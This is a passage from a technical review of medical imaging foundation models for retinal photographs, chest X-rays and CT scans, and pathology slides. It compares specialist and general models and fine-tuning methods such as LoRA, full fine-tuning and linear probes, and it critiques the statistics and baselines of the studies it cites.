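| Stroke within 3 years | 0.714 | 0.754 | 0.556 (Base) | 0.586 |

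DINOv2 was generally better for eye diseases and RETFound for heart disease and stroke, and this largely held with 10% of the fine-tuning data. In some external tests of eye disease, however, RETFound did better. Cohen, Fhima and colleagues, in *Ophthalmology foundation models for clinically significant age macular degeneration detection*, compared the models on another eye disease, age-related macular degeneration, using 70,523 photographs from seven datasets. On datasets absent from fine-tuning, DINOv2 matched or beat both RETFound and a second specialist model, VisionFM.

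The evidence on heart disease is weaker than the reported P values suggest. For heart attacks, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.663 to 0.805 for RETFound and 0.638 to 0.784 for DINOv2, yet Hou and colleagues report P < 0.001 for the difference. Such a low P value would require the models' errors to have a correlation above 0.98, by the formula for two models tested on the same patients. RETFound did lead for all three outcomes at both sites, which is better evidence than any single P value.

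RETFound's pretraining images included many from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and the heart disease and stroke models were fine-tuned and first tested on Moorfields patients. Pretraining on images from the same cameras and patient population could have improved RETFound's results, much as continued pretraining on local records improved the Stanford records model. But RETFound's lead was no smaller on average in UK Biobank, and it had a similar advantage on small samples in Singapore. Retinal pretraining probably does help with diseases outside the eye, although an AUROC of 0.59 is too low to be of much use.

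In *Generalist versus Specialist Vision Foundation Models for Ocular Disease and Oculomics*, Zhou, Nderitu and colleagues (2025) tested four models on ten tasks, adding DINOv3 and a new version of RETFound to the comparison. Zhou also led the development of RETFound. RETFound-MAE is the version trained on masked images. RETFound-DINOv2 starts from DINOv2's weights and continues self-distillation on the same 904,000 retinal photographs. The UK Biobank column shows the average AUROC for predicting diseases outside the eye.

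| Model | Weights | All fine-tuning data | 10% of the data | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 1.1 billion | 0.800 | 0.705 | 0.560 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.3 billion | 0.816 | 0.728 | 0.549 |
| RETFound-MAE | 0.3 billion | 0.809 | 0.701 | 0.571 |
| RETFound-DINOv2 | 0.3 billion | 0.830 | 0.720 | 0.599 |

RETFound-DINOv2 performed best with all the data and in UK Biobank. With 10% of the data, DINOv3 was slightly ahead, and the two had the same average rank. This fits poorly with the original claim that retinal pretraining helps when labels are scarce. All four models had similar AUROCs on external tests of eye disease.

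Zhou and colleagues' confidence intervals for individual tasks are about 14 times too narrow. They resampled each test set 200 times and divided the standard deviation of the scores by √200, but that standard deviation is already an estimate of the standard error. The mistake doesn't affect the averages or the statistical test across all ten tasks, in which RETFound-DINOv2 significantly outperformed DINOv3.

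### Weak baselines

Comparing RETFound-DINOv2 with DINOv2-large, the model it started from, would most cleanly isolate the benefit of pretraining on retinal images. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, DINOv2-large averaged 0.731 over the ten tasks, so retinal pretraining apparently added 0.099. That gain is hard to believe, because Hou and colleagues had fine-tuned the same DINOv2-large to scores of 0.850 to 0.952 on three of the ten tasks, all retinopathy datasets, and it had scored higher than RETFound on each.

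Something probably went wrong in fine-tuning, because some larger models scored below smaller ones from the same family. DINOv2-small scored 0.746, higher than DINOv2-large, and the second-largest DINOv3 model, huge+, averaged 0.605 while the smallest reached 0.801. The paper describes one learning-rate schedule for every model, and a rate that suits one pretrained network can ruin the features of another. Zhou and colleagues did not investigate the low scores. They did compare RETFound with the best model from each general family, which limits the effect of those scores on their comparison. But a reader who looked only at DINOv2-large would conclude that the advantage from retinal pretraining was seven times as large as the 0.014 lead over DINOv3.

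*Compact vision models match domain-specific foundation models for several retinal imaging classification tasks* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2026) compares RETFound with networks as small as 23 million weights, using a learning rate chosen for each architecture. The benchmark first appeared in November 2025 as *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* Networks with 27 to 29 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet, matched or beat the larger ones on three of four tasks: classifying OCT scans, grading diabetic macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina) and detecting glaucoma. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which model came first on OCT and glaucoma, but the compact networks were at or near the top in both.

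RETFound-DINOv2 had a clear lead only in grading retinopathy on a five-step scale, with 71.15% accuracy against 69.61% for a compact SwinV2. Isztl and colleagues suggest that retinal pretraining helps with severity grades that are rare and look alike. Their F1 scores, which weight rare and common grades equally, are evidence against a benefit for rare grades, because SwinV2 scored 0.702 and RETFound 0.700.

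Whether a network was pretrained affected its accuracy far more than which images were used for pretraining. Pretrained networks were on average 5 to 18 percentage points more accurate than networks trained from random weights, and the largest gain came on a retinopathy dataset of 143,669 photographs. A study that compared RETFound only with local training would therefore overstate the benefit of retinal images, because pretraining on ImageNet also improves accuracy.

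This benchmark reports each model's best score on the validation set, from one training run, with no external test. The oedema task was also too easy to show differences between the models, since the best one made about three errors in 340 images. Even the oedema dataset had roughly 1,600 training images, so the study doesn't cover a clinic with 300.

### The pretraining objective and angiography

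RETFound-MAE and RETFound-DINOv2 used the same retinal photographs, yet RETFound-DINOv2 scored 0.021 higher on average. Some of this difference may come from DINOv2's better starting weights, but the two models' embeddings also differ. Zhou and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between every pair of embeddings from 250 UK Biobank photographs, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The average was 0.975 for RETFound-MAE and 0.798 for RETFound-DINOv2. If the embeddings are scaled to equal length, about 2.5% of the squared length varies between photographs in RETFound-MAE, compared with about 20% in RETFound-DINOv2.

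This may help explain the worst result for retinal pretraining. In *FOCUS*, Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to frozen models on ten public datasets. The general models averaged an AUROC of 0.828 and the ophthalmic ones 0.667. The gap was widest, at 0.162, on Brazilian photographs taken with a mobile phone. One of the seven ophthalmic models was a version of RETFound pretrained on OCT scans rather than photographs, but even if it had scored at chance, the other six would average only 0.695.

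The probes are a more likely source of bias. FOCUS used the same penalty on large weights for every model, without rescaling the embeddings. When the informative differences between embeddings are small, a classifier needs large weights to use them, and the penalty discourages that. Zhou and colleagues' linear probes gave a different ranking, with RETFound-DINOv2 first at 0.787. FOCUS is therefore good evidence that a clinic can get poor results by using an off-the-shelf probe on a specialist model, but weaker evidence that the model lacks the information.

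Angiography tests the pretraining objective on images unlike any in the models' retinal pretraining. A clinician injects a dye and photographs it as it passes through the vessels of the eye, and the images look quite different from colour photographs. In *When Specialization Helps (and Hurts)*, Pulvirenti, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on three angiography tasks. Retinal pretraining with DINOv2 or token reconstruction consistently improved performance. Masked-image pretraining made the models transfer less well, and their attention maps, which show the parts of the image a model relies on, became more uniform.

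Token reconstruction trains a model to recover an image's internal features, rather than its pixels, from a damaged copy. *Evaluating Cross-Domain Adaptation Strategies for Foundation Models* (Pulvirenti, 2025) reports that RETFound Green, a smaller model, was pretrained this way on only 75,000 photographs. More retinal images evidently do not make up for an unsuitable training objective. The results cover one public dataset, so they support avoiding RETFound-MAE for angiography more than they support a general ranking of methods.

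### What a clinic with a few hundred images gains

For common eye diseases, a clinic with a few hundred labelled photographs will probably gain little from the specialist model if it has a strong general one. SwinV2 matched RETFound on retinopathy and glaucoma at that size, and DINOv3 did about as well as RETFound-DINOv2 with 10% of the data, or about 200 images for one of the retinopathy datasets. RETFound would probably beat ResNet50 or a plain ViT-Base, but the clinic could get much of the same benefit by choosing a better general model.

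The case for using RETFound is stronger when the signs are subtle and labels are few. The clearest examples are diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease in the Singapore study. But a clinic can detect the first two much more reliably with a blood test and a blood pressure cuff, so the advantage is mostly useful for research or for diseases that are harder to test for. RETFound may also help with rare eye diseases. *Classification of Inherited Retinal Diseases Using Artificial Intelligence Models for Fundus Autofluorescence* found that it beat a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, probably because the training set was small. ResNets also did well on several of the diseases, so RETFound's advantage may be partly due to another weak baseline.

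A clinic would also have to grade more than "a few hundred images". The 500-image retinopathy experiment used 100 photographs of each grade. In the dataset that Isztl and colleagues used, 8.2% of photographs showed severe retinopathy short of the most advanced stage, so finding 100 of them would mean grading about 1,200 photographs. The clinic would then need more for testing, and a test set of a few hundred would be too small to detect a difference of 0.014 between two models. The adaptation method can make a larger difference than that. *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* found that a linear probe on RETFound did substantially better than fine-tuning it on a small dataset.

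Medical training makes a larger difference when a clinic has no labels. Restrepo and colleagues asked language models that accept images whether each photograph showed retinopathy, without fine-tuning them. Google's MedGemma models, which are trained on medical data, averaged an AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.685 for general-purpose language models. General image models with probes trained on each dataset did about as well as MedGemma. But MedGemma scored only 0.656 on glaucoma, so a clinic would still need its few hundred labelled photographs to find out which diseases it can use the model for.

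## Chest scans: how much of the model to retrain

With retinal photographs, how a clinic adapted a model could matter more than which model it chose. *Benchmarking Foundation Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Prognosis Prediction in Medical Imaging* is the broadest comparison of adaptation methods. It adapted three convolutional networks and eight foundation models to predict COVID-19 patients' outcomes from chest X-rays, using the same images for every method.

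### Six COVID-19 prediction tasks

The benchmark has six tasks from four public datasets. Two of the tasks use the same 1,585 patients from six Italian hospitals, and for these the team always tested on a hospital left out of training. The table gives AUPRC for DenseNet121, the best convolutional network on average, and DINOv2-small, one of the better foundation models.

| Outcome | X-rays with / without it | Guessing | DenseNet121, full | DINOv2-small, full | DINOv2-small, LoRA rank 4 / 8 / 16 | DINOv2-small, linear probe |
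|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe disease, Italy | 746 / 839 | 0.47 | 0.819 | 0.846 | 0.762 / 0.757 / 0.765 | 0.755 |
| Death, Italy | 249 / 1,336 | 0.16 | 0.670 | 0.460 | 0.532 / 0.499 / 0.550 | 0.418 |
| Admission to intensive care | 28 / 71 | 0.28 | 0.833 | 0.699 | 0.807 / 0.545 / 0.866 | 0.611 |
| Death in intensive care | 146 / 243 | 0.38 | 0.693 | 0.366 | 0.385 / 0.660 / 0.393 | 0.419 |
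| Death, New York, one X-ray each | 182 / 1,183 | 0.13 | 0.626 | 0.474 | 0.520 / 0.204 / 0.509 | 0.450 |
| Death, New York, all X-rays | 4,897 / 8,742 | 0.36 | 0.617 | 0.715 | 0.621 / 0.614 / 0.603 | 0.547 |

Averaged over all eleven models, full fine-tuning ranked above LoRA and linear probes on every task. The gap was often largest when few patients had the outcome. PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and captions, predicted death in the Italian patients with an AUPRC of 0.642 after full fine-tuning, 0.385 with a linear probe and about 0.22 with LoRA. For severe disease, which about half the patients had, its LoRA and probe scores were nearly the same. The paper attributes LoRA's poor results to class imbalance, but the two tasks also differed in the outcome being predicted.

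The largest models were an exception. With one X-ray per New York patient, the linear probe worked best for DINOv2-large, which has 300 million weights. It scored 0.419, compared with at most 0.305 for LoRA and 0.265 for full fine-tuning. With every X-ray from the same patients, LoRA reached 0.678, the probe 0.549 and full fine-tuning 0.463.

The paper attributes this change to having ten times as many images, but the mix of images also changed. Patients who died had about 27 X-rays each and survivors about 7, so using them all raised the share of positives from 13% to 36%. It also added later images, some taken closer to the patient's death. The description of the cross-validation doesn't mention keeping each patient's X-rays in the same fold. If they were split across folds, a model could have scored higher by recognising patients from training.

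LoRA's scores also vary erratically with rank. On the New York patients with one X-ray each, DINOv2-small did well at ranks 4 and 16 but barely beat guessing at rank 8. A shortage of trainable weights would have hurt rank 4 most. The team used the same optimiser and starting learning rate for every method, and LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so some of these runs may have failed to train.

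Failed runs probably also affect the paper's ranking of BitFit, which trains only the bias terms. The ranking uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. On the same New York task, ten of the eleven models tuned with BitFit scored exactly 0.132, most with an AUPRC close to guessing. Ten different networks are unlikely to get the same score unless they have all learned almost nothing. BitFit's apparent lead over LoRA is therefore weak evidence for using it.

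For the few-shot tests, the team trained on 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 X-rays per class and kept the natural class balance in the test sets. Scores were low and inconsistent, and linear probes did best on average. The team left out full fine-tuning because it expected overfitting, so these tests can't show whether full fine-tuning would have scored lower. In the intensive care admission task, which has only 28 positive cases, a fully fine-tuned DenseNet121 scored 0.833, but each test fold contained about six of those cases and the standard deviation across folds was 0.286.

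### What a low-rank update can change

LoRA replaces a layer's weights W with W + BA and trains only B and A. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, LoRA at rank 8 trains 16,384 weights, 1.6% of the 1,048,576 in W.

The output for an input x becomes Wx + B(Ax). A reduces the 1,024 inputs to eight numbers, and B maps those eight to the 1,024 outputs. The correction B(Ax) therefore depends on only eight combinations of the inputs in each layer, which may be too few when there are many patients to learn from.

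In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this limit reduces performance, using three adult datasets with about 78,000 to 153,000 training X-rays each. LoRA at rank 16 lowered AUROC by 0.013 to 0.051 compared with full fine-tuning, and it did worse in all 15 comparisons. Its learning rate was ten times higher than that of full fine-tuning, so a low rate does not explain the gap. A frozen DINOv3 model with 7 billion weights also did worse than fully tuned networks with fewer than 90 million. Full fine-tuning is clearly better at this scale, but the study did not repeat the comparison with a few hundred X-rays.

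### TANGERINE with 10%, 40% and 100% of the labels

CT scans are three-dimensional, so they take more work to label and more computation to process than two-dimensional images. McConnell, Vasudev and colleagues (2026), in *A computationally frugal, open-source chest CT foundation model for thoracic disease detection*, pretrained an open model called TANGERINE on 98,588 chest scans. They used the same masked-image method as RETFound, but with cubes in place of patches. They split each scan into 4,096 cubes, hid three quarters of them, and trained the model to fill in the hidden ones.

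The team then fine-tuned all of the model's roughly 312 million weights, setting each layer's learning rate to 0.75 times that of the next layer. Over 24 layers, this shrinks the rate to about a thousandth, so the earliest layers change very little. The method is a compromise between full fine-tuning and retraining only the later layers.

TANGERINE's best result was on interstitial lung abnormalities, subtle changes that can precede lung scarring. When fine-tuned on 10% of the training labels, it beat every comparison model fine-tuned on all of them. The dataset has 920 scans and about half are used for training, so 10% is roughly 46 scans.

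Two things made this comparison easier for TANGERINE. The scans came from SUMMIT, a London screening study that also supplied 12% of TANGERINE's pretraining data. McConnell and colleagues kept the test patients out of pretraining, but the model had still learned from the same screening programme. The comparison also left out the strongest rival, Google's cloud-based CT model, because data-sharing rules prevented the team from sending it SUMMIT scans.

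Google's model was included in the comparison on RadChest, a set of 3,630 scans from Duke University that were not part of TANGERINE's pretraining data or SUMMIT. Averaged over 17 findings, TANGERINE and Google's model tied when all the labels were used. TANGERINE did worse with 40% of the labels, or about 700 scans, and the difference was not significant with 10%.

To reach this tie, the team retrained all of TANGERINE, but they could train only a small classifier on top of Google's model because its service returns only embeddings. With its weights frozen, TANGERINE came third on RadChest, so Google's embeddings were probably better for these findings, and fine-tuning made up the difference. Full fine-tuning also beat frozen embeddings on TANGERINE's other tasks, most of all for cancer. The frozen version takes much less computing, since its classifier trains in minutes on an ordinary processor.

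The P values in this study need some caution because they come from training each model five times with different random seeds, which captures chance variation in training but not in which patients were in the test set. One of the cancer test sets has 18 cancers among about 900 scans. For such a set, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.057 at an AUROC of 0.85, enough to hide a sizeable difference between models or produce one by chance.

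### MedImageInsight on adults and children

A hospital can also avoid retraining by describing the disease in words. *MedImageInsight* introduced an open model trained on many kinds of medical image with text and labels. The model converts images and text into embeddings that can be compared directly. To detect pneumonia, the hospital writes one description of an X-ray with pneumonia and another of a normal X-ray, and the model picks the description whose embedding is closer to that of the patient's image.

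In *Beyond the Prompt*, Fay, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026) tested how prompt wording affected results on X-rays of adults and children. On data similar to the model's training data, the Matthews coefficient differed by up to 46% between prompts, and the share of pneumonia cases detected by up to 56%. The team then combined several text and image embeddings to rely less on any one phrase. When labels were scarce, this beat both linear probes and fine-tuning, by up to 43% for adults and 35% for children.

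These are the largest gains, so a typical hospital should expect smaller ones. The result makes sense because a probe has to learn to recognise pneumonia from a handful of X-rays, while the prompt uses what the model learned in pretraining. The hospital still needs some labelled X-rays to check its prompt.

Frozen embeddings can also lack information that a task needs. *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models* used MedImageInsight and two other frozen models to find blood clots in the lungs on CT. The three models scored between 0.680 and 0.684, below the 0.721 of an existing CT network. A more complex classifier on top of the embeddings may not help. On the same data, *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* found that logistic regression beat small neural networks by 0.014 when both used MedImageInsight's embeddings.

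A hospital may have labels for adults but want to use the model on children. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) tuned eight models on 11,894 adult X-rays and tested them on children without further training. AUROC reached about 0.92 in adults and about 0.78 in children, and it fell by more than 0.10 for every model. Retraining more of the model improved the children's results on average, though not for every model, so retraining less did not generally protect against the change of patients.

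Part of that loss may come from the children's X-rays or their labels, which seem to be harder for any model, rather than from the move to children. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained networks on children's X-rays from the same dataset and reached an AUROC of only 0.73 to 0.74, whichever network or pretraining they used. They predicted three findings and Inácio and colleagues predicted five, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but local training would not necessarily restore an AUROC of 0.92.

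### How fine-tuning damaged MedSAM

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at tasks it could already do. *When Adaptation Hurts* (Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues, 2026) studied this with MedSAM, a model pretrained on over a million medical images. A user draws a box around a lesion and MedSAM traces its outline. The team fine-tuned it on photographs of skin lesions, then tested it on breast ultrasound and mammograms. A radiology department that uses one model for several kinds of image faces the same risk, though none of the images in these tests were chest scans.

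The score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect outline scores 1. The table shows the change in Dice from the original MedSAM, averaged over boxes that ranged from exact to much too large.

| Method | Weights trained | Skin, same dataset | Skin, new dataset | Breast images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA in encoder and decoder | 4.4 million | +0.021 | +0.026 | −0.176 |
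| LoRA in encoder only | 4.1 million | −0.001 | −0.005 | −0.043 |
| Decoder only | 4.1 million | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.052 |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.7 million | +0.007 | +0.008 | −0.018 |

Standard LoRA improved performance the most on skin images but reduced it the most on breast images. A hospital that compared methods only on skin lesions would have chosen standard LoRA without seeing the loss on breast images.

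The losses depend heavily on how accurately the user draws the box. With exact boxes in both training and testing, full fine-tuning raised the ultrasound score from 0.82 to 0.90 and encoder-only LoRA raised it to 0.91, while standard LoRA lowered it to 0.78. With boxes enlarged by 100 pixels, all three did worse than the original. The tuned models had probably learned to follow the box closely, which helps only when the box is accurate.

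To see what had changed inside the model, Haralovic and colleagues passed the same images through the original and tuned versions and compared each layer's outputs. Let X and Y hold those outputs, with one row per image and each column centred on zero. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 if the layer still arranges the images in the same way, and falls as the arrangement changes. On breast images, similarity in the decoder, which draws the outline, had a correlation of 0.73 with the change in Dice. For the encoder, which processes the image, the correlation was only 0.09. Haralovic and colleagues conclude that tuning the encoder is fairly safe and that disturbing the decoder does the damage.

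The weight counts cast some doubt on this explanation. The "encoder-only" method reportedly trained 4.1 million weights, but rank-8 adapters on every matrix in an encoder of MedSAM's size would hold only about 1.3 million. The decoder alone has 4.1 million, so either the reported count is wrong or the method also trained the decoder. Decoder-only tuning also did far less harm than standard LoRA, even though it changed the decoder.

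The number of trained weights was a poor guide to how much the model changed. On ultrasound with exact boxes, the fully tuned model had an overall similarity to the original of 0.96, compared with 0.79 for standard LoRA, which trained less than a twentieth as many weights. LoRA's learning rate was ten times higher, which may account for much of the difference. A hospital that chooses LoRA to preserve the original model's abilities should still test the tuned version on every kind of image it will be used for.

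## Tissue slides: models that recognise the hospital

A pathologist usually diagnoses cancer by examining a thin slice of tissue under a microscope. Laboratory staff first stain the slice with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other tissue pink. A scanner can then produce a digital slide, which software cuts into small square patches for a model to process. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) names tissue processing, staining reagents and scanners as sources of variation unrelated to disease.

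Every laboratory does these steps a little differently, so slides from one hospital tend to look alike. In Camelyon, a public collection of lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals, patches from Utrecht are markedly more purple than those from Nijmegen. Many pathology models learn by self-distillation, as DINOv2 does. This method rewards features that are constant within an image but differ between images, such as stain colour.

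Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, found that one model, Phikon-v2, produced embeddings of the Camelyon patches that clustered by hospital, regardless of whether a patch contained cancer. Three hospitals that used the same scanner model shared a cluster, while the other two, each with a different scanner, formed separate clusters. Much of the hospital signature may therefore come from the scanner.

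### The robustness index

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured this effect on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings. Their robustness index is

R = Σ (neighbours with the same cancer type) / Σ (neighbours from the same hospital)

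where both sums run over all the patches. Suppose a breast cancer patch from hospital A has these 50 neighbours:

| | From hospital A | From other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 18 | 12 |
| Other cancers | 17 | 3 |

Of this patch's neighbours, 30 share its cancer type and 35 share its hospital, so this patch alone would give a ratio of 30/35, or 0.86. The 18 neighbours that share both count in both the numerator and the denominator, which moves the ratio closer to 1.

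In this dataset, an embedding that encoded neither cancer type nor hospital would also score about 1, because a random neighbour is as likely to share the cancer type as the hospital. An embedding organised purely by cancer type would score about 4, and one organised purely by hospital about 0.25.

The ten foundation models scored between 0.74 (Phikon-v2) and 1.2 (Virchow2), and only Virchow2 scored above 1. A logistic regression on the embeddings identified the hospital with 93 to 99% accuracy for all ten, including 96% for Virchow2, but the cancer type with only 69 to 83%. For the study's only other network, which was trained too narrowly to count as a foundation model, accuracy was lower for both the hospital (69%) and the cancer type (49%).

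The hospital also affected the models' mistakes. De Jong and colleagues classified patches by their nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours that led to confusion between breast and colon cancer. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from the same hospital as the misclassified patch, compared with 20% expected by chance.

### How a hospital becomes a diagnosis

A hospital signature in the embedding does harm mainly when the hospital is related to the diagnosis in the training data. This happens easily in a small dataset, for example when a cancer centre supplies most of the tumours and a community hospital most of the benign biopsies.

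Suppose a team has 100 cancer slides, 90 from hospital A and 10 from hospital B, and 100 benign slides, 10 from A and 90 from B. Labelling every slide from A "cancer" and every slide from B "benign" would be right 90% of the time. Training minimises the average error, so the classifier will use the hospital as well as the tissue.

The odds of cancer in this training set are 9 to 1 at hospital A and 1 to 9 at hospital B. A slide from hospital B might show a cell pattern that is five times as common in cancer as in benign tissue. If the embedding reliably identifies the hospital, a classifier that fits the training data well multiplies 5 by 1/9, which gives odds of 0.56 to 1, or a 36% risk, and classifies the slide as benign. If half of hospital B's future patients have cancer, the correct risk for that slide is 83%.

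A random test set won't reveal the problem. It has the same mix of hospitals and diagnoses as the training set, so the shortcut raises the test score. At a third hospital, the predictions may depend on whether its stain looks more like A's or B's. The team could check accuracy within each hospital, but a test set of 40 slides would include only about two benign slides from A.

This example uses a linear probe, but full fine-tuning minimises the same error and can also strengthen the features that identify the hospital. Hospitals serve different populations, so a hospital's signature can become a proxy for patients' demographics.

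Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, created this bias deliberately with 400 prostate biopsies from two hospitals. They trained linear probes on four frozen models, raising the correlation between hospital and diagnosis from none to complete while keeping the number of slides fixed. They then tested the probes on balanced data from the same hospitals. Averaged over the range of correlations, the probes on all four models lost some of their above-chance accuracy, but the loss varied widely, from 6.5% with MOOZY to 24.5% with Prov-GigaPath.

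### Twenty models and a revised index

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Its benchmark, PathoROB, uses a revised index that counts only neighbours sharing either the biological class or the hospital, but not both. The index is the fraction of these neighbours that share the biological class, which in the example above is 12/(12 + 17), or 0.41. It runs from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 means that more of these neighbours share the biological class than the hospital.

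*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. The scores correlated with the amount of training data (0.692). BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, describes a case in which a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue.

However, more pretraining data doesn't guarantee robustness. In tests by Grisi and colleagues on Camelyon, Hibou-L scored 0.013 despite pretraining on over a million slides, while CONCH, pretrained on about 21,000 slides and on captioned images, scored 0.662. A DINOv2 model trained on everyday photographs scored 0.561, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models, although it was slightly worse than all of them at recognising tumours.

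The revised index also leaves out patches that have no neighbours of the kinds it counts. On Camelyon, these made up between 54% and 90% of patches, depending on the model. Grisi and colleagues instead compared every patch's distance to the same tissue from another hospital with its distance to different tissue from its own. Even for Virchow2, one of the two best models on this measure, 13% of patches were at least as close to different tissue from their own hospital as to the same tissue from another.

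### Stain normalisation and batch correction

Stain normalisation changes the colours of each image to match a reference slide before the model processes it. Batch correction adjusts the embeddings, for example by shifting each hospital's embeddings so that every hospital has the same average. Neither requires retraining the foundation model. Kömen and colleagues found that these methods considerably reduced errors caused by differences between hospitals, but even combining them did not eliminate those errors.

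One reason is that a correction can remove signs of disease along with the signature. Trillium's *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* notes that the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for cancer and 0 for benign tissue. In the 200-slide dataset above, its average is 0.9 at hospital A and 0.1 at B. Subtracting each hospital's average leaves cancers from A at 0.1 and benign slides from B at −0.1, which shrinks the gap between them from 1 to 0.2. Some correction methods can account for the diagnosis, but a new patient's diagnosis is unknown.

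Colour can also help identify cancer. In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) recoloured images to imitate five laboratories and trained small ResNet-18 networks, rather than foundation models, on four at a time. With random colour changes during training, the average AUROC on the held-out laboratory was 0.894. Three stain normalisation methods scored lower, at 0.883, 0.865 and 0.827. A classifier given only colour statistics still reached 0.725, so normalisation probably discarded some real evidence of cancer.

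Hua and Zhou also tested a frozen foundation model, Phikon. A linear probe scored 0.879, and a small neural network trained on two differently coloured versions of each image scored 0.923. A hospital can therefore make its classifier less sensitive to stain without changing the foundation model, though the test used only simulated colour differences.

Another approach is to fine-tune the foundation model to ignore the signature before teaching it any clinical task. Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv did this with ten models and raised the models' average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's index on Camelyon rose from 0.019 to 0.702, although the fine-tuning data included none of the Camelyon hospitals. The average score on a set of slide-level clinical tasks also rose slightly, from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100. The method doesn't make every model robust, since the older Phikon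 reached only 0.244 on Camelyon.

This approach may not require retraining all the weights. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, used a variant of LoRA with strong image alterations and found fewer traces of the source dataset in the embeddings. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that a small trainable update using public images improved both robustness and performance on most tasks. A hospital could start from a model adapted this way, which would probably be less prone to shortcuts. Across the 20 models that Grisi and colleagues tested, those with a higher index generally lost less accuracy when the training data linked hospital and diagnosis.

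### Nine slides from one hospital

A model can also recognise individual slides. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on 2,770 patches from nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient. The task was to tell benign tissue from three Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the glands look. The difference between patterns 3 and 4 can determine whether a patient gets treatment or only monitoring.

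Accuracy was 72 to 80% when the training and test patches came from the same slide, but fell to 47 to 60% when the classifier trained on eight slides and was tested on the ninth. The embeddings also predicted which slide a patch came from with 81 to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. All nine slides came from the same hospital, so differences between hospitals can't explain the drop.

Some of the drop comes from the mix of patterns on each slide. Based on the paper's patch counts, always guessing a slide's most common class would be right 55% of the time on average, compared with 46% for always guessing pattern 4. A classifier trained and tested on the same slide can learn that slide's most common class, which could account for about 9 points of the 20-to-27-point gap. The lowest scores on new slides, 47%, are barely better than always guessing pattern 4.

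HistoEncoder, a model trained only on prostate tissue, was the most accurate on new slides and the best at identifying slides. Virchow2, the most robust model in the study by de Jong and colleagues, tied for the lowest accuracy on new slides. This ranking is uncertain because it rests on only nine slides, but a model that carries less information about a slide's origin isn't necessarily better at grading it.

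### A near-perfect score for head and neck cancer

Results from small pathology datasets can still look excellent. Nicke, Michelsen and colleagues (2026), in *Sample‐Efficient Transfer Learning for Histopathological Detection of HNSCC*, tested Tissue Concepts, a foundation model trained without any head and neck cancer data. They froze its weights and trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to tell tumour patches from normal ones. With 10 annotated patients, it reached an average AUROC of about 0.90 on the remaining patients. The same network pretrained on everyday photographs reached only 0.87 with 50 patients.

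This is good evidence that pathology pretraining reduces the number of patients a hospital has to annotate. An expert still had to outline a lot of tumour, because the classifier used every patch from those 10 patients, or about 3,000 patches if the patients were typical. The normal patches came from outside the outlined areas, often on the same slides as the tumours, so the hospital's signature is less useful as a shortcut.

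The slides came from several institutions, but the team split them by patient rather than by hospital, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would work at a new hospital. The choice of patients also matters. When the team trained on tumours from one part of the head and neck and tested on the others, average balanced accuracy ranged from 0.83 for the base of the tongue to 0.59 for the lip, where 0.5 is chance.

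The near-perfect AUROC of 0.9994 comes from a separate experiment in which the team fine-tuned Tissue Concepts on a public collection of 1,224 microscope photographs and tested whether it could separate tumour from normal tissue in the lower-magnification ones. This result does not show that a foundation model was necessary, since two earlier studies using other networks reported slightly higher accuracy on the same collection (98.75%, compared with 98.04% for Tissue Concepts).

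The score is also weak evidence of performance on new patients. Hua and Zhou audited the collection and found that its 1,224 photographs came from 230 patients, but the files don't identify which photographs came from the same patient. Anyone using the public files therefore cannot ensure that the training and test sets contain different patients. Fourteen photographs also appeared twice, once labelled as cancer and once as normal.

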